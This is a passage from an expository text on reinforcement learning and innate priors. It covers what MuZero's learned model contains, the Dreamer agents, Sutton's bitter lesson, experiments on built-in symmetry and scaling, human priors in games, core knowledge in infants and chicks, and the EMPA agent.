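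No part of this formula compares the hidden state with the actual board. If *g* ignores the removal of captured stones, its predictions of good moves and of the winner will go wrong a few moves later, and training will push it to take captures into account. It learns the effects of a move only as far as they improve those predictions. Schrittwieser and colleagues point out that the agent can make up its own internal rules, so long as they help it plan accurately.

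The four-by-four tile grid shows how far such a model may depart from the real rules. Suppose a player wins as soon as the top row is yellow. The colours of the other twelve tiles never affect the top row, since a click flips the same tiles whatever their colours. MuZero could therefore leave those twelve colours out of its hidden state and still plan perfectly.

### Results and amounts of training

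MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly outperformed it at Go, using a somewhat smaller network. For each board game, it trained on a million batches of 2,048 positions. DeepMind used 1,000 of Google's AI chips to generate the games and 16 to train the network.

MuZero's learned model of Go also worked well in searches much longer than those used in training. MuZero trained with about a tenth of a second per move. When Schrittwieser and colleagues gave it up to ten seconds, it played as well as AlphaZero, which searched with the true rules.

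In the 57 Atari games, MuZero's median score was 2,041% on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%. It beat the previous best system in 42 of them. It trained on 20 billion frames per game, which is more than ten years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. A more data-efficient version, MuZero Reanalyze, learned more from old games by running new searches on them. It trained on 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of play, and reached a median of 731%.

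MuZero scored zero in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the human tester scored 4,753. In that game, a player earns the first points only after a long series of correct actions. MuZero's model learns from rewards and from values based on rewards, so if MuZero never scores, the model has almost nothing to learn from.

### What MuZero still received

AlphaZero's search uses the programmed rules to find the next position, list the legal moves and recognise the end of the game. MuZero's search doesn't use the rules for any position after the current one. It can therefore include illegal moves, but the stored games used for training contain none, so the network soon learns to give them very low probabilities. The search can also continue past the end of a game, where the network is trained to keep predicting the same result.

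The designers still supplied several other parts:

| | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | 2015 Atari system | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next state when looking ahead | programmed rules | programmed rules | no lookahead | learned model |
| Removal of illegal moves | throughout the search | throughout the search | not needed | at the current position |
| Tree search | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Convolution | yes | yes | yes | yes |
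| Input | board planes | board planes | pixels | board planes or pixels |

MuZero received a correct list of the allowed actions before every real move. Those allowed actions are part of a game's rules, so Schrittwieser and colleagues slightly overstate when they write that MuZero played the board games "without any knowledge of the game rules".

The input also contained some human knowledge of the games. For chess, the designers extended the history from eight positions to 100 so that MuZero could predict draws correctly. The fifty-move rule covers fifty moves by each side, so a shorter history wouldn't show whether it applied. The dynamics function received each chess move as planes marking the square a piece left, the square it went to and any promotion, so it didn't have to learn that a move takes a piece from one square to another.

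Finally, MuZero had an environment that enforced the real rules, ended each game and gave the result as a reward. This is less of a concession than the others, because nobody can learn the rules of a game without contact with something that follows them. But it does mean MuZero never had to work out from the board alone what counted as winning.

### Does MuZero's model contain the rules?

Two groups have tested what MuZero's model contains. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained small versions of MuZero with an added decoder, a network that turns hidden states back into pictures. They used 9 × 9 Go, three Atari games and Gomoku, in which the first player to get five stones in a row wins. In the board games, the pictures stayed accurate for a few imagined moves but had blurred by the twentieth. In Atari, small moving objects such as the ball and the ghosts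 soon blurred or vanished.

The search trees for Gomoku contained illegal positions. In some, a player had put a stone on an occupied point, and in others, play had continued after a win. In one case, White completed five in a row after Black had already won, and the model's value estimate still favoured Black. Its estimates of the result stayed accurate for about ten moves beyond the end of a game. The decoded positions show that a MuZero model can represent the board, but not that DeepMind's did, because training with a decoder pushes the hidden states to preserve the board. The decoder made little difference to playing strength.

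Guei and colleagues also explain how MuZero can plan well with an inaccurate model. Each value the search collects contains some error, but the search averages these values, so the errors cancel if the model overestimates about as often as it underestimates. They found this pattern in Go. In Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, where the models were worse, scores fell when the search grew to thousands of simulations.

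He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, examined how accurate the model is when the agent departs from its usual behaviour. They trained agents on Breakout and two simple control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. From positions the agents had reached, they tried every possible sequence of four or eight actions and compared the model's predicted rewards with the actual rewards. The model's error tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. In the two control tasks, models from early in training also gave poor predictions of how the same agent would play after it had improved. A search that uses such a model may overlook better play because the model's predictions don't show that it is better.

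He and colleagues then ran the search without the agent's learned move probabilities or value network. They gave every action the same initial probability and estimated values by playing random moves inside the model. With the learned model, this search failed completely in the landing task and Breakout. In the pole task it had some success, but far less than the same search with the true rules. MuZero normally avoids this problem because its learned move probabilities steer the search towards familiar actions, where the model is most accurate.

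The programmed rules of Go are as accurate for foolish moves as for good ones, but the models in these tests were less accurate for foolish moves. This may be less of a problem in DeepMind's board-game models, since MuZero handled very long searches in Go well. But those searches also followed the learned move probabilities, so they don't show how accurate the model is for moves that MuZero would hardly ever consider.

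A network can pick up information about legal moves without being given board planes or a list of what is allowed. OthelloGPT is a transformer that learned to continue games of the board game Othello, though not to win them, from sequences of moves alone. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, trained simple classifiers on its internal activations. The classifiers could tell legal moves from illegal ones, and could tell whether a move was illegal because the square was occupied, because it failed to trap an opponent's disc or because it was out of turn.

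### Dreamer: planning only during training

Most of MuZero's successors extend the range of games it can handle. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes Stochastic MuZero, which handles chance in games such as backgammon, and Sampled MuZero, which handles very large or continuous sets of actions. EfficientZero adds to the loss the squared difference between the hidden state that *g* predicts and the one that *h* computes from the next real observation. This lets the model learn even when there is no reward, but the added term is one more part that the designers chose.

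DreamerV3 removes tree search. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes its world model, which compresses what the agent observes, predicts the next compressed state and the reward, and reconstructs the original observation. A second network, the actor, chooses actions, and a third, the critic, estimates future rewards. Both learn from sequences of up to 16 steps that the world model generates. In the real environment, the actor chooses each action directly, without looking ahead.

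DreamerV3 also needs no retuning for each new kind of task. Rewards are a typical obstacle, because settings that work for a reward of 1 may fail for a reward of a million. DreamerV3 compresses such quantities with the function

symlog(*x*) = sign(*x*) × ln(|*x*| + 1)

which turns 1 into about 0.7 and a million into about 13.8. With techniques like this, a single configuration outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks, including Atari games and robot control. The published version, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, appeared in *Nature* in 2025.

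The same configuration of DreamerV3 was also the first to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples or a planned series of lessons. It needed about nine days of continuous play to find one, according to Hafner in Scientific American (2025). That is roughly 430 to 650 times as long as the 20 to 30 minutes an expert player takes.

Hafner and colleagues didn't test Dreamer on Go or chess, so its success doesn't show that Go programs can do without tree search. Marcus had already observed that Atari games reward short-term tactics and depend less on search.

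*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that obtained diamonds in Minecraft without any trial and error in the game itself. It learned a model of the game from recordings that others had collected and practised only inside that model. Earlier versions of Dreamer had gained this knowledge by playing.

### Which of Marcus's claims still stand?

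MuZero disproved the strongest form of Marcus's claim about rules, because it plays Go at a superhuman level without programmers putting the transition function into its search. Marcus was wrong to think DeepMind was unlikely to do as well if it removed more human knowledge. He was partly right that a system for both Atari and board games would need more innate machinery than either of the existing systems. MuZero has tree search, which the 2015 Atari system lacked, but it has less built-in knowledge of its games than AlphaZero.

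His claim about representations holds for the board games but not for Atari. MuZero forms its own hidden states in both, but it starts from raw pictures only in Atari. His point about tree search also holds, since DeepMind's designers wrote the search into MuZero. They also wrote its learning procedure, although other researchers have since built systems that learn such procedures.

MuZero did little to address Marcus's complaint that these programs are inflexible. He noted that they might need retraining for a board of a different size. This is because the network's output has a fixed size. For Go on a 19 × 19 board, it has 362 entries, one for each point and one for passing, while a 9 × 9 board needs 82. Skill also does not carry over between games. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that an AlphaZero network trained for chess cannot play Go well, and MuZero also trains a new network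 for each game.

Marcus also asked what would happen if the goal changed, for example if the program had to lose instead of win. A person who knows how the pieces move can start on the new goal immediately. MuZero's way of learning makes this switch harder, because its model keeps only what helped it predict results under the old goal. If the tile game required all sixteen tiles to be yellow, a MuZero model that had learned to track only the top row would lack information about the other rows. An agent that had written out the effect of a click as an explicit rule could keep that rule and replace only the goal.

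People learn the rules of a new game quickly, whereas MuZero needed an enormous amount of play. Marcus takes such differences as a sign that machines lack the right innate knowledge. The difference in training alone can't establish this, because an adult learning a new game also has many years of experience with objects, pictures and other games.

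## Does built-in structure still help when data and compute are plentiful?

With a better prior, MuZero might have needed fewer than the 20 billion frames it trained on for each Atari game. But a simulator produced those frames, so they required only computing time, which keeps getting cheaper. Designers might therefore gain more by waiting for faster computers than by working out what a learner should know in advance. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) makes the best-known case for this view.

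### Sutton's argument

Sutton starts from the exponential fall in the price of computation. He then makes four claims about the history of AI:

1. Researchers have often tried to build their own knowledge into their programs.
2. This always helps in the short term.
3. In the long run it stops helping, and can even hold back further progress.
4. Breakthroughs eventually come from the opposite approach, which puts more computation into search and learning.

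In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program a human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton concludes that designers should build in only methods of discovery, and leave out what people have already discovered. The things he would leave out include space, objects and symmetries, which all appear in some form on Marcus's list of ten.

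In these cases, the winning programs had less built-in human knowledge and also used far more computation, so the history can't show how much each change contributed. Sutton accepts that building in knowledge and relying on more computation need not conflict. He thinks they do in practice, because time spent on one is not spent on the other, and because built-in knowledge tends to make a method more complicated and harder to scale up.

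His last case, computer vision, fits his argument less well. Researchers abandoned their hand-designed edge detectors, but he acknowledges that the networks that replaced them still used convolution and "certain kinds of invariances". A year earlier, Marcus had called convolution "the prior that has made the field of deep learning work". He also quoted LeCun's conclusion from 1989, when LeCun was developing convolutional networks, that "generalization goes up ... as the amount of built-in knowledge goes up".

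Convolution is a better counterexample to Sutton than tree search or attention because its translational invariance is an assumption about pictures. Critics can point out that people designed tree search and attention too, but Sutton recommends search by name, and attention assumes little about any particular subject. Attention is the operation in a transformer that lets each part of the input draw information from every other part.

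### What could a prior improve?

Arguments about the bitter lesson often fail to distinguish three possible benefits of a prior. A prior can let a learner reach a given accuracy from fewer examples. It can also reduce the computation needed to reach that accuracy, which is a separate benefit because a program can go over the same few examples thousands of times. Or it can lead to a better final result than a learner without the prior could reach with any amount of data and computation.

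When researchers train one kind of network at many sizes, they often find that its error follows a curve of this form:

error = *E* + *F* / *C*^γ

*C* is the amount of computation, and *E* is the error that remains however large *C* becomes. A prior improves the final result only if it lowers *E*. If *E* is close to zero, a prior that lowers *F* reduces the error by the same factor at every budget, while one that raises γ helps more as the budget grows. Sutton's third claim implies that built-in knowledge eventually increases the error, by raising *E* or lowering γ.

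### How a symmetry saves examples

A *symmetry* is a change to the input that leaves the right answer the same or alters it in a known way. Rotating a Go board doesn't change who is winning, so the value of the position is *invariant*. The best move rotates with the board, so it is *equivariant*. In symbols, a function *f* is equivariant if *f*(*g*·*x*) = *g*·*f*(*x*) for every change *g*, so rotating the input and then applying *f* gives the same result as applying *f* and then rotating the output.

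AlphaGo Zero trained on eight versions of a Go position, which come from the board's four rotations, each with and without a mirror reflection. A learner that treats all eight alike may need only an eighth as many examples.

The saving is slightly smaller if some positions look the same after a turn. Suppose a learner must work out, for each of the 65,536 arrangements of the four-by-four tile grid, whether a player can still turn every tile yellow. Turning or reflecting the grid never changes the answer. If the learner treats all the versions of an arrangement as one, 8,548 cases remain, 7.7 times fewer. The hypothesis space shrinks from 2^65,536 rules to 2^8,548, and the number of examples in the earlier guarantee falls by almost the same factor of 7.7.

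In chess, the same assumption is false. If the position is rotated by half a turn, a white pawn that was one step from promotion has almost the whole board to cross. A network that must give both positions the same value will misjudge at least one of them, and more data can't correct the error. Left-right reflection is a true symmetry except while a player can still castle. Marcus counts the decision to leave these symmetries out of AlphaZero as a use of human knowledge too.

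Designers can build a symmetry into the network, for example with convolution, or they can use *data augmentation*, which means training an ordinary network on transformed copies of its examples. *Scaling MLPs* (Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann, 2023) illustrates convolution with a six-pixel image and a layer with two outputs. An unrestricted layer has twelve separate weights. Convolution with a two-by-two filter sets four of them to zero and makes the other eight share four values, so whatever the layer learns at one position also applies at the other.

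### Do large datasets replace convolution?

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) tests the Vision Transformer, an image model without most of this structure. The model cuts each picture into square patches and processes them with a transformer as if they were words in a sentence. At the start of training, it has no information about which patches are neighbours.

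Researchers trained Vision Transformers and ResNets, a standard family of convolutional networks, on random samples of 9, 30 and 90 million images and on the full set of 303 million. They then tested how well the learned features classified pictures in ImageNet, a standard benchmark. The Vision Transformer did much worse than a ResNet that used similar compute when both were trained on 9 million images, but better when they were trained on 90 million or more.

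By then the Vision Transformer had learned some of the structure that convolution builds in. It gave similar position codes to patches close together or in the same row or column, and parts of its early layers attended only to nearby patches. Its prior for the next task therefore included the layout of images, which no programmer had written in.

Bachmann and colleagues also removed the patches. They used multi-layer perceptrons, plain networks that take in all the pixels as one long list. Such a network would learn just as well if someone scrambled the pixels of every picture in the same way. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, their best network trained from scratch got 75.4% right, compared with 93.2% for a small ResNet. After pretraining on 12 million other images, a larger version reached 94.2%, or 95.5% when it averaged its answers over 100 crops of each picture.

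Bachmann and colleagues conclude that scale can make up for a poor inductive bias. On CIFAR-10, the perceptron matched a ResNet trained on that dataset alone, but it needed 12 million additional images to do so. On the harder ImageNet test, the perceptron reached only 51.5% accuracy with pretraining and averaging, while the ResNet reached 69.7% without pretraining. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the perceptron, which saw smaller versions of the images.

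The perceptrons also depended heavily on augmentation, which included flipped and cropped copies of the pictures. One that was pretrained on the 12 million images without augmentation scored 69.9% on CIFAR-10, while the same design with augmentation and no pretraining reached 75.4%. Augmentation therefore helped more here than millions of extra photographs, and it relied on knowledge that people supplied, such as the fact that a flipped picture of a dog still shows a dog.

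Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, ran a closer comparison on a problem with exact symmetries. They simulated solid objects falling and colliding, and trained networks to predict the objects' next positions from their previous two. Rotating, shifting or reflecting the whole scene, including the direction of gravity, leaves the laws of motion unchanged. One network was an ordinary transformer, and the other had these symmetries built in.

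The number of distinct training examples varied by a factor of 100,000, while total computation stayed fixed. As examples became scarcer, the ordinary transformer fell further behind the network with built-in symmetry. With data augmentation, it caught up on small datasets after thousands of passes over the same examples. So building in a symmetry reduces the number of examples needed, but designers who know the symmetry can get much of that benefit through augmentation, without a special network.

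### Does built-in structure save computation?

Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that Vision Transformers needed a quarter to half as much computation as ResNets to reach the same accuracy. This supports Sutton's claim that built-in knowledge eventually gets in the way, but the ResNets were an old design. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues pretrained a newer convolutional network on about 4 billion images. After further training on ImageNet, it reached 90.4% accuracy on that dataset, using about 110,000 core-hours on Google's AI chips. They estimated that a Vision Transformer that had scored 90.2% would need about 120,000 core-hours, and one that had scored 90.45% about 280,000.

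Smith and colleagues see this result as support for the bitter lesson, because data and computation mattered more than the choice between two sensible designs. But the result also counts against Sutton's third claim, since convolution did not hold the network back even at that scale.

Hardware affects such comparisons. Smith and colleagues had tuned their network for one type of chip, and it ran less well on others. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that newer Nvidia chips widened the gap in favour of transformers. A prior that reduces the arithmetic a network needs may therefore save little time on the machines people have.

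Brehmer and colleagues trained two transformers, one with built-in symmetries and one without, on practically unlimited data, with budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. The symmetric transformer had about half the error at every budget. According to their fitted curve for the ordinary transformer, halving its error would take about 13 times as much computation. However, networks with the same nominal number of operations could differ in training time by as much as a factor of ten, and the symmetric design used the chips less efficiently. Much of the saving could disappear in practice unless engineers improve the software.

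The values of γ, 0.268 for the ordinary transformer and 0.236 for the symmetric one, were too close to tell apart. The experiment therefore can't show whether the advantage would persist at the budgets of large language models, which were about a million times greater.

A later study found an advantage that grows with scale. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained networks on 34 million molecules to predict their energy and the force on each atom. Rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged and rotates the forces. The last column of this table follows from their values of γ:

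| How the network represents geometry | γ | Computation needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Relative positions, with no rotational symmetry built in | 0.142 | 130 times as much |
| Arrows that turn with the molecule | 0.173 | 55 times |
| Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 15 times |
| More complex quantities that turn with the molecule | 0.403 | 6 times |

The order was the same when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time in hours on identical chips. Augmenting the data with five rotated copies of each molecule didn't close this gap. Training used six times as much computation, and γ stayed at about 0.14.

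They conclude that designers should not leave a model to discover fundamental symmetries for itself. Their results suggest, however, that the choice of built-in representation may matter more than symmetry. Moving from no rotational symmetry to the simplest symmetric network raised γ only from 0.142 to 0.173. The last three networks all respect rotation, so symmetry alone can't explain the large differences between them. Those differences probably come from how richly each network describes the arrangement of the atoms, which is also built-in structure.

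Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also left out ordinary transformers, the comparison that would matter most to Sutton, because they were unstable on this task. The largest models in the study had to fit on a single chip with 40 gigabytes of memory.

The ordinary transformer in the falling-objects experiment was not a blank slate either, as Brehmer and colleagues point out. It treated the pieces of each object's surface as an unordered set, and half of its attention was restricted to pieces of the same object. Both networks also had to move each object as a rigid whole, which improved their predictions substantially in early tests. The experiment therefore measured the benefit of building rotations, shifts and reflections into a network that already had built-in knowledge of objects.

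### Is the final result better?

These experiments provide little evidence about *E*, the error that no amount of computation removes. Both teams set *E* to zero because that fitted their results, so the curves can't show a difference in the error that remains.

In image recognition, networks with very different priors have reached similar accuracy. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) describes a modernised convolutional network that matched or beat transformers of similar size after large-scale pretraining. *CoAtNet* (2021), which combines convolution with attention, has the highest ImageNet score among the networks discussed here, at 90.88%. That is less than half a percentage point above the best pure transformer, and the two networks differed in more than their use of convolution.

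Protein structure is the most commonly cited case against built-in symmetry. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) presented AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind system that predicts this shape from the amino acid sequence. Its final stage, the structure module, gave each amino acid its own frame of reference and was designed so that rotating all the frames together would rotate the predicted shape in the same way.

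AlphaFold 3 dropped built-in rotational symmetry. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) replaced the structure module with a diffusion model, a network that learns to recover the true positions of atoms after random noise is added to them. To make a prediction, it starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. The designers randomly rotated and shifted the training structures instead of building the symmetry into the network.

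AlphaFold 3's developers made the change because removing most of the structure module's complexity from AlphaFold 2 had reduced accuracy only modestly, and because frames designed for amino acids were awkward for DNA, drugs and other molecules that the new system had to handle. AlphaFold 3 was more accurate than its predecessor even on single proteins, but much else had changed too, so the comparison was not a controlled test of symmetry. The new system also kept a lot of specialised structure, including 48 processing blocks that track the relations between pairs of amino acids or atoms.

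*SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) also removed those pair representations. It uses general-purpose transformer blocks and learns to handle rotation from rotated training examples. On one benchmark it came close to AlphaFold 2, with an average score of 0.837 against 0.863, where 1 is a perfect match. On a harder benchmark it scored 0.720 against 0.845.

AlphaFold 2 also compares each protein with related sequences from other organisms, so these gaps don't measure the value of its architecture alone. ESMFold is a fairer comparison because it has specialised folding modules but, like SimpleFold, gets its sequence information from a pretrained language model. ESMFold scored 0.853 on the easier benchmark, slightly better than SimpleFold, and 0.701 on the harder one, slightly worse.

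SimpleFold's result is weaker evidence for the bitter lesson than it appears. The largest SimpleFold model learned from almost 9 million structures, but only about 160,000 came from experiments. AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold predicted the rest, so the plain transformer learned largely from the output of systems with built-in structure.

### When experience is expensive

Extra computation produces new experience only where a program can simulate the subject. A program can simulate Go perfectly from its rules, and a physics engine generated the falling objects. Proteins have no equivalent simulator that takes little computation, so SimpleFold relied heavily on the predictions of earlier systems.

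Marcus gives the example of a young ibex on a cliff, where a few mistakes could be fatal. The ibex is better off with a small set of suitable priors than with a more flexible brain that has to learn by falling. Similarly, a robot could learn to walk by trial and error, but building it already able to walk may have advantages. Marcus also describes a mixed design, in which an animal is born with a stepping pattern and adjusts it through experience.

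Augmentation can produce more training examples from a small amount of real experience, but only if someone knows which changes leave the answer the same. AlphaGo Zero's designers knew that rotating the board doesn't change the game of Go. In a game with hidden rules, the player doesn't know whether the board can be rotated, as in Go, or has a fixed direction, as in chess. More computation lets the player consider more explanations of the moves it has already made, but it can't reveal what an untried move will do.

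## What do people bring to a game they have never seen?

People who face a game with hidden rules can't be sure what an untried move will do, but they usually guess well enough to try the useful moves first. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much these guesses help by removing the visual clues behind them. Forty people played a simple game, without instructions, in which a robot has to reach a princess. They finished in just under a minute, using about 3,000 actions. Another forty played a version in which meaningless textures replaced the pictures, and they took two minutes and about 6,500 actions. A reinforcement learner needed about 4 million actions for either version.

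### Taking the clues away

For their main experiment, Dubey and colleagues built a harder game. The player has to collect a key and take it to a door, climbing ladders and avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. They then made versions that looked or responded to the controls differently, but kept the same underlying structure and shortest solution. A different group of 120 people played each version, knowing only that they should finish quickly and use the arrow keys.

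| Version | Minutes | Deaths | Different states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Objects look like plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Objects have misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Empty space looks solid, and no two platforms or ladders match | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
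| Objects look like plain blocks among many decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| No visual clues about objects | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

Players also needed about three minutes when gravity pulled sideways or the arrow keys worked in reverse. In the version with no visual clues, so many people gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25. Many players said they could solve that version only by memorising it.

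In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. But a plain block still stands out from the background, so players could treat each one as worth visiting. The decoys made that strategy useless. A player who learns that one striped surface is a ladder can look for more stripes, unless every ladder looks different.

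Dubey and colleagues conclude that the general priors, that distinct objects are worth exploring and that similar things behave alike, matter more than specific knowledge about keys or ladders. Their results don't settle this, because the harder versions combine several changes. The decoy version also hides what the objects are, so it should be compared with the plain-block version. Hiding the objects' meanings multiplied the playing time by 2.4, and adding decoys multiplied it by a further 1.8. Hiding the meanings therefore had the larger proportional effect, but decoys added more minutes, 3.4 compared with 2.5.

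The altered versions might also have been harder to see. To check this, Dubey and colleagues gave smaller versions of the game to a reinforcement learner with an added reward for curiosity. Hiding the meanings, the objects or the usable surfaces made no significant difference to its performance, but it needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike. They attribute this slowdown to the learner's use of convolution. The learner therefore had a built-in version of one of the priors they were studying, although they describe reinforcement learners as starting *tabula rasa*.

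Human priors can also mislead. In another game with a robot and a princess, thirty people went straight to the princess, which ended the game, and so missed the rewards hidden in the empty space. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Core knowledge

People have to learn that keys open doors, but their tendency to divide a scene into separate objects may originate much earlier. Kinzler and Spelke (2007), in *Core systems in human cognition*, argue that human knowledge rests on four specialised systems, for objects, agents, number and geometry, with a possible fifth. Spelke (2023), in *Précis of What Babies Know*, lists six, adding places and social beings. She calls them *core knowledge* and argues that they work automatically and unconsciously from birth, and that people share them with many other animals.

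Each system covers a few abstract properties. Objects are solid and move along continuous paths, while agents cause things to happen and pursue goals efficiently. For number, Spelke notes in lecture slides that six-month-olds' ability to compare sets depends on the ratio between the sets' sizes. Spelke (2013) reports that young infants expect objects to persist and to move on contact, but have no consistent expectations about shadows or piles of sand.

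Infants can't explain what they expect, so researchers measure how long they look at things. A baby who sees the same display repeatedly looks at it less and less, then looks longer when something seems to have changed. In one experiment that Spelke describes, four-month-olds watched a rod whose middle was behind a block. The researchers then removed the block and showed either one complete rod or two pieces with a gap between them. If the rod had been still, the infants looked equally long at both displays, so they apparently had no expectation about the hidden part. If its visible ends had moved back and forth together, the infants treated them as parts of one connected object.

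The rod itself had to move; movement of its image across the infant's field of view was not enough. Infants also saw a connected rod when they moved along with it, which kept its image in the same place. In another experiment, appearance mattered little. Two familiar objects of different shapes and colours came out from behind a screen in turn, but when the screen was removed, infants were no more surprised to see one object than two.

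### Are these priors innate?

Four-month-olds have already had months of visual experience, so evidence from infants of this age fits both early learning and abilities that need no learning, according to *Origins of Knowledge*, a review of research on animals that can move about soon after birth. In *How do babies come to know what babies know?*, Moore and Lewkowicz (2024) object that Spelke treats core knowledge as a product of evolution without explaining how it develops in an individual.

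Newborn chicks offer a better test, because they can walk on their first day and researchers can control everything they see. *When shapes are more than shapes*, a review of how people and animals perceive living things, describes experiments in which chicks with no previous visual experience were sensitive to face-like patterns, to the way animals move and to simple shapes that started moving by themselves. The chicks are unlikely to have learned this by looking.

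Chicks also become attached to the first conspicuous object they see, as they normally would to their mother, and follow it. *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024) describes chicks raised without ever seeing one object pass behind another. When the object they were attached to later disappeared behind one of two screens, they spent more time near the correct screen. They expected the object to still exist, although nothing they had seen showed that hidden objects do. As the title indicates, they kept this expectation even after experience that contradicted it.

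Chicks may still need some experience, however. Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, cite evidence that chicks develop object permanence only if they see objects moving slowly and smoothly. Some relevant experience may come before birth. Spelke describes activity in the eyes of fetal mice that resembles the flow of images an animal sees when it walks forward. A brain could use such signals to prepare for vision before any light reaches the eyes, so the boundary between innate and learned is less clear in animals than in machines.

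### Raising neural networks like chicks

Pandey, Lee and colleagues used results from 35 chicks that spent their first week with one virtual object, seen from a limited range of angles. In the second week, the chicks could recognise it from eleven new ranges. The researchers built a virtual copy of the chamber, recorded 10,000 pictures from the position of a simulated chick, and trained convolutional networks on them without labels. A simple classifier using the networks' features could then tell the object from an unfamiliar one in new views 68.5% to 82.6% of the time across five training methods, compared with 50% for guessing. Unlike the chicks, the classifier learned from labelled examples.

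Part of this ability came from the networks' structure. A 10-layer network with random weights scored 60.1%, and a 34-layer one scored 76.1%. With the most successful training method, the smaller network rose to 88.9%, while the larger one gained only 4.2 points, reaching 80.3%. The larger network's structure gave it a higher starting score and left it less to learn, but didn't lead to a better final result.

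*Computational origins of shape perception* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2025) went further by using transformers, which lack convolution's assumptions about space. The simulated chick saw one rotating object with a different colour and shape on each side. Before training, the networks grouped new objects by colour. After training on 80,000 pictures, all but the smallest grouped them by shape. They learned this by treating pictures close together in time as similar, and failed when the researchers shuffled the pictures. They also did worse if the simulated chick kept its head still. Convolutional networks could handle these restricted views, but they also failed when the pictures were shuffled.

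The transformers still had help from the researchers, who programmed the simulated chick to move around and keep looking at the object. A real chick has to do this for itself. In tests on video from adults' head-mounted cameras, the transformers learned about shape only if the researchers removed or altered the colour in some of the pictures. An artificial retina that was sensitive to colour only in a small central area, as human eyes mostly are, had the same effect. Evolution could therefore favour learning about shape through the structure of the eye, without putting any representation of shape into the brain.

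Artificial agents that control their own movement have been less successful. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) compared chicks with reinforcement learners in matching environments. Like the chicks, the learners came to prefer the familiar object, but they were far worse at recognising objects. One possible reason is that they had to find useful views for themselves, although their learning method also differed.

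Similar work uses video from cameras worn on children's heads. *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (2023) reports that general-purpose networks trained on such video learned broad categories and could locate objects, though they focused less on objects than networks trained on ImageNet. *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective* (2024) used recordings of one child aged 6 to 31 months. Networks trained on the recordings as video learned more robust representations of objects than networks trained on them as separate images.

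These results weaken the argument that a child's experience is too poor to teach it about objects, but they don't show that children learn this way. The recordings in the second study began at six months, after the age at which infants pass Spelke's tests, and the child's own interests helped determine what the camera recorded. Recognising an object is also different from expecting it to still exist when it is hidden behind a screen. Pandey, Wood and Wood state that their ingredients are sufficient for shape perception, not that they are necessary.

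### EMPA: a program that starts with objects

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, did not try to explain where human priors come from. They built similar ones into a program called EMPA, the Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent, to see whether it would learn as fast as people. EMPA describes games in part of an existing language for writing Atari-style games. Each description has three parts:

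- *objects*: whether each kind of object moves, how fast, and whether it chases or avoids anything
- *interactions*: what happens when two kinds of object touch, such as one pushing, destroying or picking up the other
- *endings*: which kinds of object must run out for the player to win or lose

The first two parts give the transition function, and the third gives the goal condition. Even with only ten kinds of object, the language can describe more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ games. EMPA starts by giving them all equal probability and then applies Bayes' rule:

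*p*(θ | *s*, *a*) ∝ *p*(*s* | θ, *a*) × *p*(θ)

Here θ is a possible description of the game, *s* is the sequence of states so far and *a* is the sequence of actions. Since *p*(θ) is the same for every description, EMPA gives the most weight to the one that makes the observed states most probable.

Suppose a red block moves one square to the right three times in a row. An object that moves randomly, with equal chances of staying put or going in any of four directions, would do this with probability (1/5)³, or 1 in 125. A projectile travelling right at that speed would certainly do it, so the three moves favour the projectile explanation by 125 to 1. Collisions provide evidence even faster. A description's likelihood is multiplied by 1 − ε if it correctly predicts a collision's outcome and by ε if it doesn't. If ε were 0.01, seeing the player destroy a blue block once would favour "the player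 destroys blue blocks" over "the player pushes blue blocks" by 99 to 1.

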